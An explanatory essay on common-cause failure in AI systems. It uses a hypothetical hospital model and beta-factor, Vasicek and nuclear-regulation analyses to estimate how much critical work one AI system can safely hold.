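# How much critical work one automated system can safely hold when its failures are correlated

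## The question and the terms it needs

When one automated system does several jobs on which people's safety depends, a single fault can stop or corrupt all of them at once. Engineers have studied this problem for decades in reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, mostly to learn how far they can rely on backup equipment. General-purpose AI models broaden the problem because one model can do many tasks that separate machines and people used to do. How large a share of critical work can one system do before people and backups can no longer make up for its failure?

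Suppose a hospital group runs four jobs on one AI model. The model ranks arriving patients by urgency (triage), checks prescriptions for wrong doses and dangerous combinations, allocates beds and draws up staff rosters. The group and its single shared model are hypothetical, but hospitals already use AI for some of these jobs. *The CARE Framework* (Varghese, 2026) describes AI command centres that handle bed assignment, staffing prediction and patient transfers. Becker's Hospital Review's *15 health systems that have signed enterprise AI deals in 2026* (2026) lists network-wide contracts for purposes ranging from clinical documentation to workforce management. In KFF's *AI at Scale* (2026), the chief transformation officer of HCA Healthcare, an American company with about 190 hospitals, explains that it uses separate AI products to draft doctors' notes and plan staffing, and is testing a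 third, built on Google's Gemini model, for the 60,000 handoffs its nurses make each day.

Suppose the model makes 35,000 decisions a day and its vendor has shown that it is right 99% of the time. It then makes an average of 350 wrong decisions a day, or about 128,000 a year. These errors might be scattered at random, a handful on each ward, where staff who know the patients would catch many of them. Or the model might be right about everything for 361 days of the year and wrong about everything for the other four. It might also be wrong every day about the same kind of patient, such as those with reduced kidney function, and right about everyone else. The accuracy is about 99% in all three cases, but a hospital that could cope with scattered errors might not survive four days of entirely wrong decisions.

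Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same complaint about benchmark scores. Accuracy alone does not show whether a system fails predictably on certain tasks or randomly at the same rate, or whether its errors are formatting slips or deleted files. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. The errors also occur where a person would not look for them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the performance of leading systems "jagged" because they manage some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones.

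### The work and the system

A critical task is one whose failure causes serious harm unless someone or something else does the task in time. The time available depends on the task. Stopping triage becomes dangerous within minutes, whereas a hospital can run on yesterday's roster for a shift or two. Writing the staff newsletter is not critical, because stopping it never causes serious harm.

Takeover capacity is the amount of failed work that people or backup systems can do before serious harm occurs. If the hospital's pharmacists, nurses and managers could make 12,000 of the model's 35,000 daily decisions in time, they could easily handle 350 scattered errors, provided somebody notices them. A full day without the model would leave 23,000 decisions unmade. Takeover capacity is also divided by skill, because a rostering clerk with spare time cannot check prescriptions.

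The share held is the fraction of an organisation's or a sector's critical tasks, or of their volume, that depends on one system. "One system" here means everything that a single cause can make fail together, however many copies, products or suppliers that includes. This definition is broader than the everyday one and follows engineering practice. *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand's lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why one item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the others failed with it. Looking for coupling factors in effect means looking for similarities between items, such as the same design, software, procedures, maintenance staff or location. Items open to the same shared failure form a "common cause component group". *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill,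 Bao and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to software in digital control systems, where the analyst must group components by the software attributes they share.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) defines an AI system's "substrate" as the components whose failures it inherits: the foundation model (the large general-purpose model underneath), the data used to fine-tune and align it, the software that connects it to tools, the filters around it and the computers that host it. Two products from different vendors can share any of these.

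The boundary of "one system" therefore depends on the cause of failure. If the hospital runs triage and prescription checks in one data centre and the other two tasks in another, all on the same model, a power cut at one centre would stop two tasks, while a flaw in the model would stop all four. The hospital has a different share held for each possible cause, and it can't find the largest from a list of its suppliers.

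### Three measures of the share

Even for a known cause, the answer depends on what one counts. The table gives invented but plausible figures for the hospital group, which has twenty critical tasks. The last column shows the number of serious harms per year that would occur if nobody did the task, minus the number that still occur when the model does it.

| Task | Decisions a day | Serious harms prevented a year |
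|---|---|---|
| Triage | 2,000 | 240 |
| Prescription checks | 30,000 | 180 |
| Bed allocation | 2,500 | 50 |
| Staff rostering | 500 | 30 |
| The model's four tasks | 35,000 | 500 |
| All twenty critical tasks | 50,000 | 2,000 |

The model holds 20% of the critical work by number of tasks (four of twenty), 70% by volume, and 25% by its portion of the total risk reduction. Under a rule that capped any one system at half the critical work, this hospital would comply by number of tasks and by risk reduction, but not by volume.

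The choice of measure also changes which task the hospital would move to a different system. Moving prescription checks lowers the model's share by volume from 70% to 10%, and its share of the risk reduction to 16%. Moving triage lowers its share by volume only to 66%, but lowers its share of the risk reduction further, to 13%.

Counting tasks is the weakest measure, since the result depends on how finely the tasks are divided. If prescription checking is split into separate checks for dose, allergy and interaction, the model holds six of twenty-two tasks, or 27%, although nothing in the hospital has changed. Volume is easy to record and is the right measure to compare with takeover capacity, because staff have to do the work decision by decision. But it counts a routine repeat prescription the same as a suspected stroke. Risk reduction comes closest to what matters but is the hardest to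 measure, because it requires estimating the harm in a hospital where nobody does the task.

Adding up the harms task by task, as the table does to reach 500, also assumes that each task fails alone while the others keep working. A well-staffed ward catches some bad prescriptions, and good bed allocation reduces the harm from some triage errors, so the harm from losing all four tasks together could exceed 500. An accurate figure for the share of risk reduction has to compare the hospital with all of the system's tasks working to the hospital with all of them lost at once.

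### How failures are related, and whether anyone notices

Two failures are independent when one does not change the probability of the other. For example, a mistyped ward code that spoils Tuesday's roster does not affect the chance that a broken link to the pharmacy records will stop the prescription checks on Thursday.

A shared-cause failure, which engineers call a common-cause failure, is two or more failures with the same cause. In the hospital, an update might make the model misread patients' ages, so that triage scores and dose checks both go wrong. O'Connor's *The Danger of Common Cause Failure* gives an example from aviation. Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, with 172 people on board, lost all three engines because each had leaked oil past missing O-ring seals. A working engine might have made up for a failed one, but someone had made the same mistake on all three.

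Propagation means that one failure causes the next. The model gives a patient too low a triage score, so the bed allocation places the patient on a general ward, and the roster then provides too few intensive-care nurses. Bed allocation and rostering both worked as designed, but on wrong input. Which defence works depends on whether the failure propagates. Checking triage scores before they reach the bed allocation can stop propagation, but it does nothing about a misread age that enters the dose check directly. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that extra copies at the end of the chain do not help either, because every copy receives the same error from upstream.

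Failures with the same cause can happen at different times. In Rausand's example, humidity raises the failure rate of all the gas detectors in a damp room, but they may fail far apart in time. Jones applies this to spares in *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability*, a NASA paper. A spare kept switched off survives a single external event that destroys the running units, but it doesn't protect against a design defect because it has the defect too. If the hospital kept a second copy of its model idle at another site, it could use the copy after a fire, but the copy would also misread the ages.

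Failures also differ in whether anyone can see them. In an outage the system stops, for example because the data centre loses power, and staff see blank screens and switch to paper. In a silent failure the system keeps running but gives wrong results that nobody has yet noticed. The CBS News report *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes what appears to be a silent failure. For months a nurse at Erlanger Baroness hospital in Chattanooga took fentanyl left over from surgery. Sentri7, software that uses AI to detect missing drugs, did not flag discrepancies that the state nursing board said it should have. The cause is disputed. One specialist in drug theft suspected that people had used the software wrongly, and the maker said it remained confident in its product. American hospitals have no duty to report such malfunctions, so there is no count of how often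 they occur.

Silence matters because takeover capacity is useless until somebody knows there is work to take over. A six-hour outage would stop about 7,500 of the hospital's prescription checks, and all of them would be visibly missing. A silent fault that corrupted only 2% of the checks would produce 600 bad results a day, or 18,000 if it lasted a month.

### The beta factor and the floor on redundancy

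The usual remedy for an unreliable device is to add a second one that can do the same job. Engineers call this arrangement redundancy and each device a channel. Suppose the hospital has two channels for checking prescriptions, and each fails with probability 0.01 on any given prescription. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is a hundred times lower than with one channel.

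The beta factor, written β, corrects this sum for shared causes. It is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause which also fails the others in its group. The measure goes back to Fleming and, as *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) notes, is still the default in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. With a beta factor of 0.1, each channel's failure probability of 0.01 splits into a shared part of 0.001 and an independent part of 0.009. Both channels fail if the shared cause strikes, or if both happen to fail independently:

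0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, to three significant figures.

That is about eleven times the figure for independent channels, even though nine in ten failures are still independent. The remaining tenth, which the channels share, accounts for more than 92% of joint failures.

For n identical channels with failure probability p, the probability that all of them fail is close to βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. Adding channels shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. The next table shows the results for p = 0.01.

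| Channels | Independent | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.000198 | 0.00108 | 0.00900 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 0.00100 | 0.00900 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.000100 | 0.00100 | 0.00900 |

Adding identical channels cannot reduce the probability of system failure below the probability that a shared cause makes them all fail. Jones (2025) states this as a general rule for spacecraft and other high-reliability systems in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, and adds that using more than two or three identical units usually brings little benefit. To lower this limit, a designer has to make each channel more reliable or give the channels less in common. One way to give them less in common is diversity, which means doing the same task with systems that differ in design, data or supplier.

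*How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?* (Harden, 2017), by another NASA analyst, illustrates the size of the effect with a spacecraft communication line. Harden gave the line a notional failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and added up to seven more. Two independent lines would both fail in one mission in a million. With shared causes at the rates seen in nuclear plants, the probability that both fail rose to 1 in 14,300, and even with eight lines the probability that all fail was only as low as 1 in 233,200. His results keep falling slowly as lines are added, while those in the table above level off, because he used a finer model in which some shared causes disable several lines but not all of them, so the contribution from shared causes also shrinks as the group grows.

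Rausand describes the IEC 61508 method for choosing beta, a checklist of about forty questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity and training. It yields a beta factor between 0.5% and 5% for the computing part of a safety system and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Jones puts common causes at about a tenth of all failures. These figures describe industrial and aerospace equipment, and there is no good reason to apply them to two copies of one AI model, which have the same flaws by construction. When Ghanem and Al-Bander applied the beta-factor model to AI systems that audit other AI systems, they assumed, rather than measured, a shared fraction of 0.90 for an auditor from the same model family. With that value, a second copy in the hospital would cut the failure probability only from 0.01 to 0.009, and further copies would do almost nothing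 (last column of the table). How much better models from different developers would do has to be measured.

Redundancy can add its own minimum failure probability. Someone or something has to compare the channels' answers and choose between them, with no backup unless the designer supplies one. Tunctürk and colleagues worked this out for three AI models that read hazard statements from a chemicals database and whose answers went to a majority vote. If the voting step fails with probability v, the whole system fails with probability at least v, however good the models are. In their small trial of nine substances, a voting step that failed 5% of the time would have wiped out most of the advantage over using the middle-ranked model alone.

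The beta-factor model also holds the total failure probability fixed, so lowering beta automatically raises the independent part. In the example, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the independent part from 0.009 to 0.0099. If a hospital removed a shared cause, its independent failure probability would not rise, and Rausand warns that practitioners often forget to compensate for this.

### Backups for one task, and several tasks on one system

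The correlation discussed so far is between backups for the same task. Correlation between different tasks that one system holds, such as triage and bed allocation, matters just as much. Both are covered by a definition by Rausand and Lundteigen, which includes shared causes that defeat a single safety function and those that defeat several.

Suppose each of the hospital's four tasks is out of action on 1% of days and has no backup. If the failures are independent, at least one task is down on about 14 days a year, and all four are down together once in 100 million days. If a single cause is behind every failure, all four tasks are down together on just under four days a year, and none is down on any other day. In both cases the hospital loses an average of 14.6 task-days a year. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives the general theorem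 that positive dependence between failures lowers the chance of at least one failure, raises the chance that everything fails, and leaves the expected number of failures unchanged.

A vendor could fairly use that result to argue for concentration, since the hospital gets fewer bad days. The argument holds if every failure is equally intolerable, whatever its size. But hospital staff can usually cover for one missing task and not for four, and in that case the rarer, larger failure is worse.

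The two kinds of correlation also need different remedies. Backing up the prescription check with a different model makes the check less likely to fail. Spreading the four tasks over four unrelated models makes them less likely to fail together, but it also means more days on which at least one task is down, and it doesn't make any single task more reliable. A hospital that buys a backup for every task but runs all the backups on a second copy of the same model gets very little of either benefit.

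A single beta factor also cannot determine how many tasks fail at once. In its basic form, it allows only one item or the whole group to fail. Models that give the same results for every pair of components can still differ widely for a large group. In one comparison in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, the models had thirty components and the same pairwise beta factor, but the average number of components lost at the first failure ranged from about two to fifteen.

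## How shared causes change the number of tasks lost at once

A beta factor is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, but staff need to know how many tasks they may have to take over on the same day. Suppose a health service runs 100 critical tasks of equal size on one AI system. Each task fails on 1% of days and stays out of action for the rest of that day. Staff and backups can take over 15 tasks a day in time to prevent serious harm, so a day with 16 or more failures is an overload.

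The health service loses an average of one task a day, because 100 × 0.01 = 1. As with the hospital's four tasks, correlation doesn't change this average, only how often tasks fail together. If failures are independent, no tasks fail on 37% of days, and six or more fail on about one day in 1,900. An overload would have a daily probability of about 6 in 10¹⁵, or about once in 450 billion years.

If a tenth of each task's failures come from a cause that stops all 100 tasks, such as a bad update, the beta factor is 0.1. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a day, and on other days each task fails independently with probability of about 0.009. The average is still one failed task a day, with 0.1 from the shared cause and 0.9 from independent failures. Days without any failure become slightly more common, at 40%. But an overload now happens about once every 1,000 days (2.7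 years), and it stops 85 more tasks than anyone can cover.

A manager would not quickly see the difference in daily records. The shared cause has a one-in-three chance of not occurring at all in three years, and until it occurs the system looks slightly better than one with independent failures.

Making the system more accurate doesn't make overloads rarer either, unless the improvement addresses the shared cause. If the vendor removed nine-tenths of the independent failures, each task would fail on 0.19% of days instead of 1%, but overloads would still happen once in 1,000 days. The beta factor would rise from 0.1 to 0.53. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, raised the possibility that common faults in engineered systems generally may differ in kind from ordinary ones, in which case work on ordinary faults would leave the common ones in place. He found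 little hard evidence either way.

### Why more tasks do not average out the risk

An insurer with many policyholders can predict its yearly claims quite well because their accidents are mostly unrelated. Having many tasks doesn't make an automated system's losses predictable in the same way, because a shared cause can make many tasks fail together, which increases the variance of the number lost.

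Let Xᵢ equal 1 if task i fails and 0 if it works. Each Xᵢ has variance σ² = p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for p = 0.01. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two tasks. The variance of the total number of failures is the sum of n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, which here is the fraction of tasks that fail:

σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

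As the number of tasks n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, so the variance approaches ρσ² but never falls below it. If the correlation differs between pairs of tasks, the same formula holds with ρ as the average.

In the example, two given tasks fail on the same day with probability 0.00108, almost entirely because of the shared cause, so the correlation between their failures is 0.099. The standard deviation of the fraction of tasks lost is 3.3 percentage points with 100 tasks and 3.1 with 10,000. If the failures were independent, it would fall from 1.0 percentage point to 0.1.

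### What changes as the system takes on more of the work

Suppose the health service puts only some of its 100 tasks on the shared system. Each of the other tasks runs on its own unrelated system, which also fails on 1% of days.

| Tasks on the shared system | Overload comes about once in | Tasks the shared cause stops beyond takeover capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 million days | 0 |
| 12 | 83,000 days | 0 |
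| 14 | 4,700 days | 0 |
| 15 | 1,700 days | 0 |
| 16 | 1,000 days | 1 |
| 50 | 1,000 days | 35 |
| 100 | 1,000 days | 85 |

A system that holds exactly as many tasks as staff can take over when it fails is too large, because one ordinary failure elsewhere on the same day would overload them. Leaving enough spare staff capacity for three ordinary failures makes overloads about fifty times rarer.

Above 15 tasks, a larger share increases the loss when the shared cause occurs, but not how often it occurs. A rule that allowed one overload in 1,000 days would therefore permit either 16 or 100 tasks on the system, although an overload would leave one task uncovered in the first case and 85 in the second. Limiting the share in this range requires a limit on the size of the loss as well as on its frequency.

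### Splitting the work among ten systems

The health service could instead divide its tasks among ten unrelated systems with ten tasks each. Each system has its own shared cause of failure, which has a probability of 0.001 a day and stops all ten of its tasks. Staff can cover ten tasks. An overload occurs if two systems fail on the same day, or if one fails on a day with at least six independent failures elsewhere. There are 45 pairs of systems, so the probability that two fail together is about 45 × 0.001² = 0.000045 a day. The second case adds about 0.000002. An overload therefore occurs about once in 21,500 days, or 59 years.

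In exchange, the health service loses ten tasks at once about every 100 days, ten times as often as the single system failed completely. This arrangement is better only if staff can cover the ten tasks each time.

It also depends on the ten systems failing independently. Suppose that a tenth of each system's shared-cause failures come from something that stops all ten, such as a shared cloud provider or foundation model. This common cause occurs with probability 0.0001 a day, and overloads return to about once in 7,300 days, or 20 years. Nearly three-quarters of those overloads stop all 100 tasks. The actual fraction of shared-cause failures that models from different developers have in common has to be measured.

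| Arrangement | Average tasks lost a day | Overload comes about once in | Tasks lost in a typical overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 | 160 trillion days | 16 |
| One system, beta factor 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 days | 100 |
| Ten unrelated systems | 1 | 21,500 days | 20 |
| Ten systems, a tenth of shared-cause failures common to all | 1 | 7,300 days | 100 |

Dividing the tasks further does little to prevent overloads once the systems share a common cause of failure. Twenty unrelated systems with five tasks each would have an overload about once in 1.6 million days. If a tenth of their shared-cause failures were common to all twenty, an overload would occur about once in 10,000 days, which is how often the common cause occurs.

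### When a shared cause weakens every task

A bad update can stop every task at once, but many shared causes are milder. A flu season that brings in unfamiliar combinations of patients might make every task more likely to fail without making any one failure certain. Credit risk has a standard model for this kind of shared cause, where a recession makes all borrowers more likely to default but only some of them do.

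*Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (Vasicek, 1991) models a portfolio of equal loans with the same probability of default, where any two borrowers' asset values have correlation ρ. With tasks in place of loans, the model works as follows.

1. Each task has a daily score, √ρ·M + √(1 − ρ)·εᵢ. M is a common factor that affects every task that day, and εᵢ is the task's own luck. All of these are independent standard normal variables, and a low score is bad.
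2. A task fails if its score falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For p = 0.01 this threshold is −2.33.
3. For a given value of M, the tasks fail independently, each with probability Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·M)/√(1 − ρ)].
4. With a very large number of tasks, independent luck averages out, so the fraction lost, L, equals the probability in step 3. The only remaining uncertainty is M.

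Working out which values of M keep the loss at or below x gives the distribution of losses:

P(L ≤ x) = Φ[(√(1 − ρ)·Φ⁻¹(x) − Φ⁻¹(p))/√ρ]

For p = 0.01 and x = 0.15, a correlation of 0.2 makes the expression in brackets (0.894 × (−1.036) + 2.326)/0.447 = 3.13. The probability of losing more than 15% of tasks is then 1 − Φ(3.13), or about 0.0009 a day. It is about 2 in a billion at ρ = 0.05 and 0.012, or about once in 83 days, at ρ = 0.5. The average loss is 1% in all three cases. The probability peaks at about 0.019 near ρ = 0.8 and then falls towards 0.01, because at a correlation of 1 either every task fails or none does.

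Under strong correlation, the loss on a typical day can also be far below the average. Vasicek's formula for the median implies that at ρ = 0.5, half of all days have losses below 0.05% of tasks, which is a twentieth of the average daily loss.

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, and the correlation between the failures themselves is much lower. At ρ = 0.2, the failure correlation is only 0.024. Matching the failure correlation of 0.099 from the bad-update example requires ρ = 0.454, which gives a loss above 15% about once in 97 days. An analyst who used the observed 0.099 as ρ would expect such a loss about once in 90,000 days or more, understating its frequency roughly a thousandfold.

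The formula is also exact only for an unlimited number of tasks. With 100 tasks, independent chance variation in individual tasks can add to the loss on bad days. At ρ = 0.05, numerical integration gives an overload probability of about 4 in 10 million, roughly 200 times the formula's figure. At ρ = 0.2, it gives 0.0012 instead of 0.0009. *Loan portfolio value* (Vasicek, 2002) shows how to adapt the model to portfolios with a finite number of loans.

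### From a chosen risk to a safe share

Banks use this kind of loss distribution to decide how much capital to hold. They choose an acceptable probability of running out of capital, find the loss they would exceed with only that probability, and hold enough to cover it. International rules set the cut-off at the 99.9th percentile of the distribution, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two authors at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity.

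The same calculation run backwards gives a safe share. For a bank the loans are given and the capital has to fit them. For the health service the takeover capacity is given, at least in the short run, and the share has to fit it. If ε is the acceptable probability of overload on any day, the system loses more than a fraction q of its own tasks with probability ε, where

q = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ·Φ⁻¹(1 − ε))/√(1 − ρ)]

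If the system holds a share s of all critical tasks, the loss at this level is s × q of the total. This loss must not exceed the takeover capacity C, also a fraction of the total, so the largest safe share is C/q. The table uses p = 0.01 and C = 15%, and excludes failures outside the system.

| ρ | Fraction of its tasks lost once in 1,000 days | Largest safe share | Fraction of its tasks lost once in 10,000 days | Largest safe share |
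|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.7% | no limit | 6.3% | no limit |
| 0.2 | 14.6% | no limit | 22.9% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 42.1% | 36% | 66.6% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 83.6% | 18% | 98.7% | 15% |

So the safe share for the same system, with the same average reliability and staff, can range from 15% to 100%, depending on the correlation and the chosen overload probability. As the correlation approaches 1, the safe share approaches the takeover capacity, provided that the system fails more often than the chosen probability allows. An organisation that doesn't know its correlation can therefore be cautious without using statistics, by keeping the share below its takeover capacity with a margin for ordinary failures elsewhere. Takeover capacity depends on staffing, skill and warning time.

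A regulator might prefer to set a fixed limit for each system without examining everything else an organisation runs. Gordy (2002) worked out when bank regulators can do this for loans. A loan adds the same risk to every portfolio only if a single common factor drives all the correlation and no loan makes up more than a tiny part of the total. Critical work often fails the condition on size. In the hospital group with twenty critical tasks, prescription checks alone account for 60% of the decisions, so a formula that assumes these conditions would give a poor estimate of the group's losses by volume.

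### How well anyone can know the numbers

These results depend on the accuracy of the beta factor or ρ used to calculate them. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, list three ways to obtain a beta factor: data from operation, expert judgement and checklists. The checklists also rely largely on judgement. In a checklist Humphreys proposed in 1987, an analyst grades a system on eight points, such as separation, training and complexity, adds up the fixed weights for those grades and divides the total by 50,000. The beta factor ranges from 0.001 for the best possible grades to 0.30 for the worst. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that some questions in the IEC 61508 checklist are hard for even the system's designers to answer, and that the scores seem arbitrary and are not explained. An improvement on one or two questions may not change the result.

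Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2023), in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models in the Quantification of Common Cause Failures*, found twenty versions of the beta-factor model. Nine estimate beta from past failures, nine from an assessment of the system's defences, and two combine methods. All twenty require expert judgement. Even when failure records exist, an expert has to decide which earlier systems resemble the new one.

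The beta factor is even harder to estimate for software, because there are fewer failures to learn from. Shorthill and colleagues adapted a hardware checklist for digital controls in nuclear plants and widened its range of beta factors to between 0.001 and 0.999, since identical copies of a program share nearly all their defects. With a range that wide, the estimate depends almost entirely on how the system is graded. In the 100-task example, overloads could occur anywhere from once in 100,000 days to once in 100. Littlewood cites hardware data with beta factors from 0.07 to 0.4, which would still leave a range from once in 1,400 days to once in 250.

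A single beta factor also lumps together causes that affect different groups of tasks. In an example from Shorthill and colleagues, three components share operating procedures, and two of those components also share a location. Their method gives each group its own beta factor, so that a fault in the procedures disables all three components and a fire at the shared location disables two. For the health service, this would mean one beta factor for the foundation model, one for each data centre and one for the patient records that several tasks read. The factors can add up to more than 1, and the analyst then has to scale them down because they represent fractions of the same failures.

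The basic beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always makes the whole group fail. According to Govardhan Rao and colleagues, it predicts lower reliability than operators observe in systems with many backups. One alternative, the binomial failure rate model, assumes that shocks arrive at random and that each component has a fixed probability of failing in each shock.

For the 100 tasks, this model gives very different overload rates for the same beta factor. In each of the following cases, shocks cause a tenth of each task's failures, as before. If a shock strikes once in 1,000 days and stops every task, overloads come once in 1,000 days. If it strikes once in 200 days and stops each task with probability 0.2, it usually stops about twenty tasks, and overloads come about once in 220 days. If it strikes once in 20 days and stops each task with probability 0.02, it usually stops about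 two, and overloads practically never happen. To tell these cases apart, an organisation has to count all shocks, including those that caused no failure. Rausand and Lundteigen name this as the model's main difficulty, because few people record such harmless shocks.

The correlation between pairs of tasks also doesn't determine how often large losses occur. The bad update and the one-factor model with ρ = 0.454 have the same failure probability for each task and the same correlation between any two failures. Yet losses of more than 15% of tasks are about ten times as common in the one-factor model. Losses of more than half the tasks are less common in it, occurring about once in 3,600 days, compared with once in 1,000 days for the bad update. Losses of more than 99% occur in the one-factor model only about once in a billion days.

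Littlewood's account of backup equipment describes a component whose probability of failure varies with its environment, and shows that the success of a backup depends on the shape of that variation. The variance determines the chance that two components both fail, but not the chance that sixteen or more out of a hundred fail, because two distributions with the same variance can give very different probabilities to the worst days. The one-factor model assumes one particular shape, derived from the normal distribution, and nobody has shown that AI failures follow it. The model gives total loss a probability near zero, even though one faulty update can stop the whole system. A prudent organisation would calculate its safe share under both models and use the smaller figure.

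### Fleets of agents and harm that no reserve can cover

Nagaraj and Lee apply the one-factor model to AI agents, systems that take actions such as moving funds or editing records. They simulate 500,000 customer sessions in which an attack sometimes makes an agent more likely to act harmfully, harder to stop and able to reach more accounts. A common factor with a correlation of 0.55 links the attacks across sessions.

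Nagaraj and Lee then calculated how much money per agent would cover the recoverable losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs $153, which is much closer to the average loss of $59. If all 256 run on one foundation model, each needs $782, about five times as much. Nagaraj and Lee say such a fleet gets no benefit from pooling, but that overstates their result, since $782 is about a third of what a single agent needs. They make clear that every parameter is illustrative, including the correlation that the fivefold gap depends on.

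They prove a counterpart to the variance floor for a fault that hits every agent at once. It uses expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst days (for example, the worst 1%), instead of variance. However large the fleet, expected shortfall stays above the ordinary expected loss by an amount that depends on how often the shared fault occurs and how much damage it does. In the 100-task example, the shared cause occurs on a tenth of the worst 1% of days, and an average of about four tasks fail on the rest of those days. Expected shortfall is therefore about 14% of tasks, against an average loss of 1%. With 10,000 tasks, it would still be about 11%.

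Expected shortfall also depends on the size of a loss, while the frequency of overloads does not. In one of their simulations, Nagaraj and Lee strengthened an agent's controls until the loss at the 99% point fell below a limit of $2,500. The average loss beyond that point never fell below the limit, because a few transfers of around $80,000 remained in the tail. Similarly, if a health service moved from 16 tasks on one system to 100, its expected shortfall would change but its overload frequency would not.

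Their most far-reaching claim is that no budget for review and recovery can reduce the risk of irreversible harm below a certain minimum. Bank capital works because a later payment can make up for lost money, but no reserve can undo a leak of patient records or a fatal dose. Their theorem states that if irreversible events of size θ occur with probability p* per session, and the only defences are review and recovery, expected shortfall at level τ is at least θ × min{1, p*/(1 − τ)}, whatever the budget. With θ = $50,000, p* = 0.0059 and τ = 0.99, the minimum is about $30,000, nearly twelve times the $2,500 limit. Only prevention, such as withholding permission to make the transfer, lowers this minimum.

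The theorem assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action, which is false in many settings. For example, a pharmacist who must approve a prescription can stop a wrong dose before it reaches the patient. Nagaraj and Lee include such review in their simulation, where reviewers block nine in ten of the harmful actions they see. But reviewers don't see every action, and about 660 irreversible events still get through per million sessions. The practical case against relying on review is therefore weaker than the theorem's, but it doesn't depend on the same assumption.

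Takeover capacity protects patients only where staff can still do the work in time. They can do so for a delayed roster, and for a triage queue if somebody notices within minutes that it has stopped. For such tasks, staff can absorb the loss as long as the system's share of the work stays below a threshold. Irreversible harm has no such threshold in Nagaraj and Lee's model, because the excess harm from a shared fault is proportional to the fraction of the fleet exposed to it. Halving the share therefore halves the excess harm, and even the first task added to the system increases it.

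## Limits on the reliability credited to one system

An organisation can calculate a safe share accurately only if it knows the failure probability and the correlation between failures, and often it knows neither well. Regulators in older industries have the same difficulty. One of their responses is to cap the reliability credit, which is the failure probability that a safety assessment allows a designer to claim for a system. Even if the system appears to be more reliable than the cap, the assessment uses the capped figure, and independent safeguards have to provide the rest of the protection.

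These figures are usually failures per demand. A demand is an occasion when the system must act to prevent harm, such as a reactor fault or a dangerous prescription.

### The nuclear limit

The *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) guide inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Under principle EDR.3, an operator that relies on backup components should generally claim no better than one shared-cause failure per 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods can support for a simple system, though it would consider a better one in exceptional cases if the operator made a strong case from accumulated data. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

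Two independent channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million demands, and three would fail together once in a billion. The cap limits the claim for either arrangement to one failure in 100,000 demands. An operator that needs higher reliability must provide at least two independent safety measures that are separate and differ in design.

The limit for software is ten times stricter. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) puts the best justifiable claim for any single computer-based safety system at one failure in 10,000 demands. Limits of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 apply to systems with less important safety roles, which can be developed to less demanding standards. An operator without a robust justification can claim no better than about three failures in ten demands. The guide is due for its next major review in December 2026 and still relies on the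 2014 edition of the principles, as revised in January 2020.

The protection at the Sizewell B reactor in England had to fail no more than once in ten million demands, a higher reliability than the cap allows for one system. The designers typically claimed 1 in 1,000 for the primary protection system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary one, and multiplied the two. Multiplying is valid only if the systems fail independently. If 1% of the secondary system's failures came from a cause that also disabled the primary, the joint failure probability would be about eleven times the target. The justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware with no software.

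According to ONR, despite much research, it is still an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent enough to multiply their claimed failure probabilities. ONR therefore expects the second line of protection to be a simple hardware system, and accepts two different computer systems only as a special case with its own detailed argument. The targets have also become harder to meet. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that the proposed UK EPR reactor needed protection that failed no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's.

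### One item with several safety functions

The nuclear principles also cover a single item that performs several safety functions, as the hospital group's AI model does. Under paragraph 172, a designer who can show that the item delivers each function independently may build each part to the standard for its own function. Otherwise, the whole item has to meet the standard for its most important function. If nobody could show that the hospital's triage and rostering were independent, the entire model, including rostering, would have to meet the standard for triage. The principles also require barriers that stop a failure in a less important item from spreading to a more important one.

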